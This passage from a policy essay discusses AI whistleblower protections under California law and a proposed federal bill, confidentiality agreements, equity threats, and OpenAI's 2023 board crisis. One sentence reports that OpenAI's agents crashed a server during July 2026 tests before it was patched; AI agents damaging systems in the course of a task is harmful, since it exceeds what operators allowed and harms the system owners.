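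The channel still has weaknesses. The law removes the duty to share a report with the accused executive but does not expressly forbid doing so. People who work for the executive may also run the investigation. If an employee complains just after a quarterly update, the directors might not hear about it for almost three months.

These protections would not cover most of Sutskever's memo, because setting executives against one another is not a catastrophic risk and is usually legal. Murati's complaint about GPT-4 Turbo would be more likely to qualify if skipping the review broke the safety framework that large developers must now publish and follow.

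The federal bill sets a lower threshold for danger and covers contractors, but it also has gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object most strongly to the requirement that a company has failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger. An employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and the company could cite almost anything it had done as a response. OpenAI, for example, patched the server its agents had crashed in July 2026 before it resumed the tests, and could have called that appropriate.

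Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover evaluators who test a model under an agreement with its developer. These evaluators do not work for the developer, but they may see it misreport their results. The bill also does not protect someone who goes public after internal reports have failed, or who reports a violation of state AI law. Karl Koch, one of the four analysts, founded and runs AIWI. All four want Congress to pass the bill, ideally in a stronger form.

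Under the federal bill, a company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but it could still ask staff to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, which found that such agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. The federal securities regulator already treats imposing a silencing agreement as a violation in itself. California's law takes a similar approach for covered employees, but it covers only reports to the authorities or people inside the company, so a promise never to criticise an employer in public might still be legal.

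It is also unclear whether the federal bill would stop a company from cancelling a whistleblower's equity, the threat Kokotajlo faced, because a court might treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. Sayidali and colleagues think adding one sentence to the bill would settle this.

Congress may also pass broader rules for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws.

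### When an intervention can repair trust

If directors cannot believe their chief executive, replacing him may be the only way to restore a working relationship. A new chief executive starts without the same history, and other executives may speak more freely once the old one has gone. OpenAI's directors expected Altman's removal in 2023 to ease the company's management problems, and they might have been right if the staff had accepted it.

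A similar argument supports bringing a leader back. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had asked for Altman's return, and many would have found it very hard to trust directors who had removed him without explaining why. His return ended the immediate threat to the company and gave him a board that believed him. This corrected a serious mistake if he had been honest all along, but if he hadn't, it removed the directors who had noticed his dishonesty and made the company less safe, because the new board trusted him more.

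Companies can also argue that dismissing people who break confidences helps everyone else speak openly. Executives will share less with safety staff if they expect leaks. That is a reasonable argument for enforcing clear rules, but employees who don't understand why a colleague was dismissed may avoid legitimate conversations too.

Complaints can sometimes repair trust without anyone removing the chief executive. AIWI examined the cases of six publicly named whistleblowers and found that all six had tried internal channels first and that each case led to some change at the company. Cases that end with no change are less likely to become well known, so most complainants can probably expect worse results. Timnit Gebru, one of the six, raised concerns about AI ethics research at Google, and her case helped lead the company to create its responsible AI unit after it had pushed her out.
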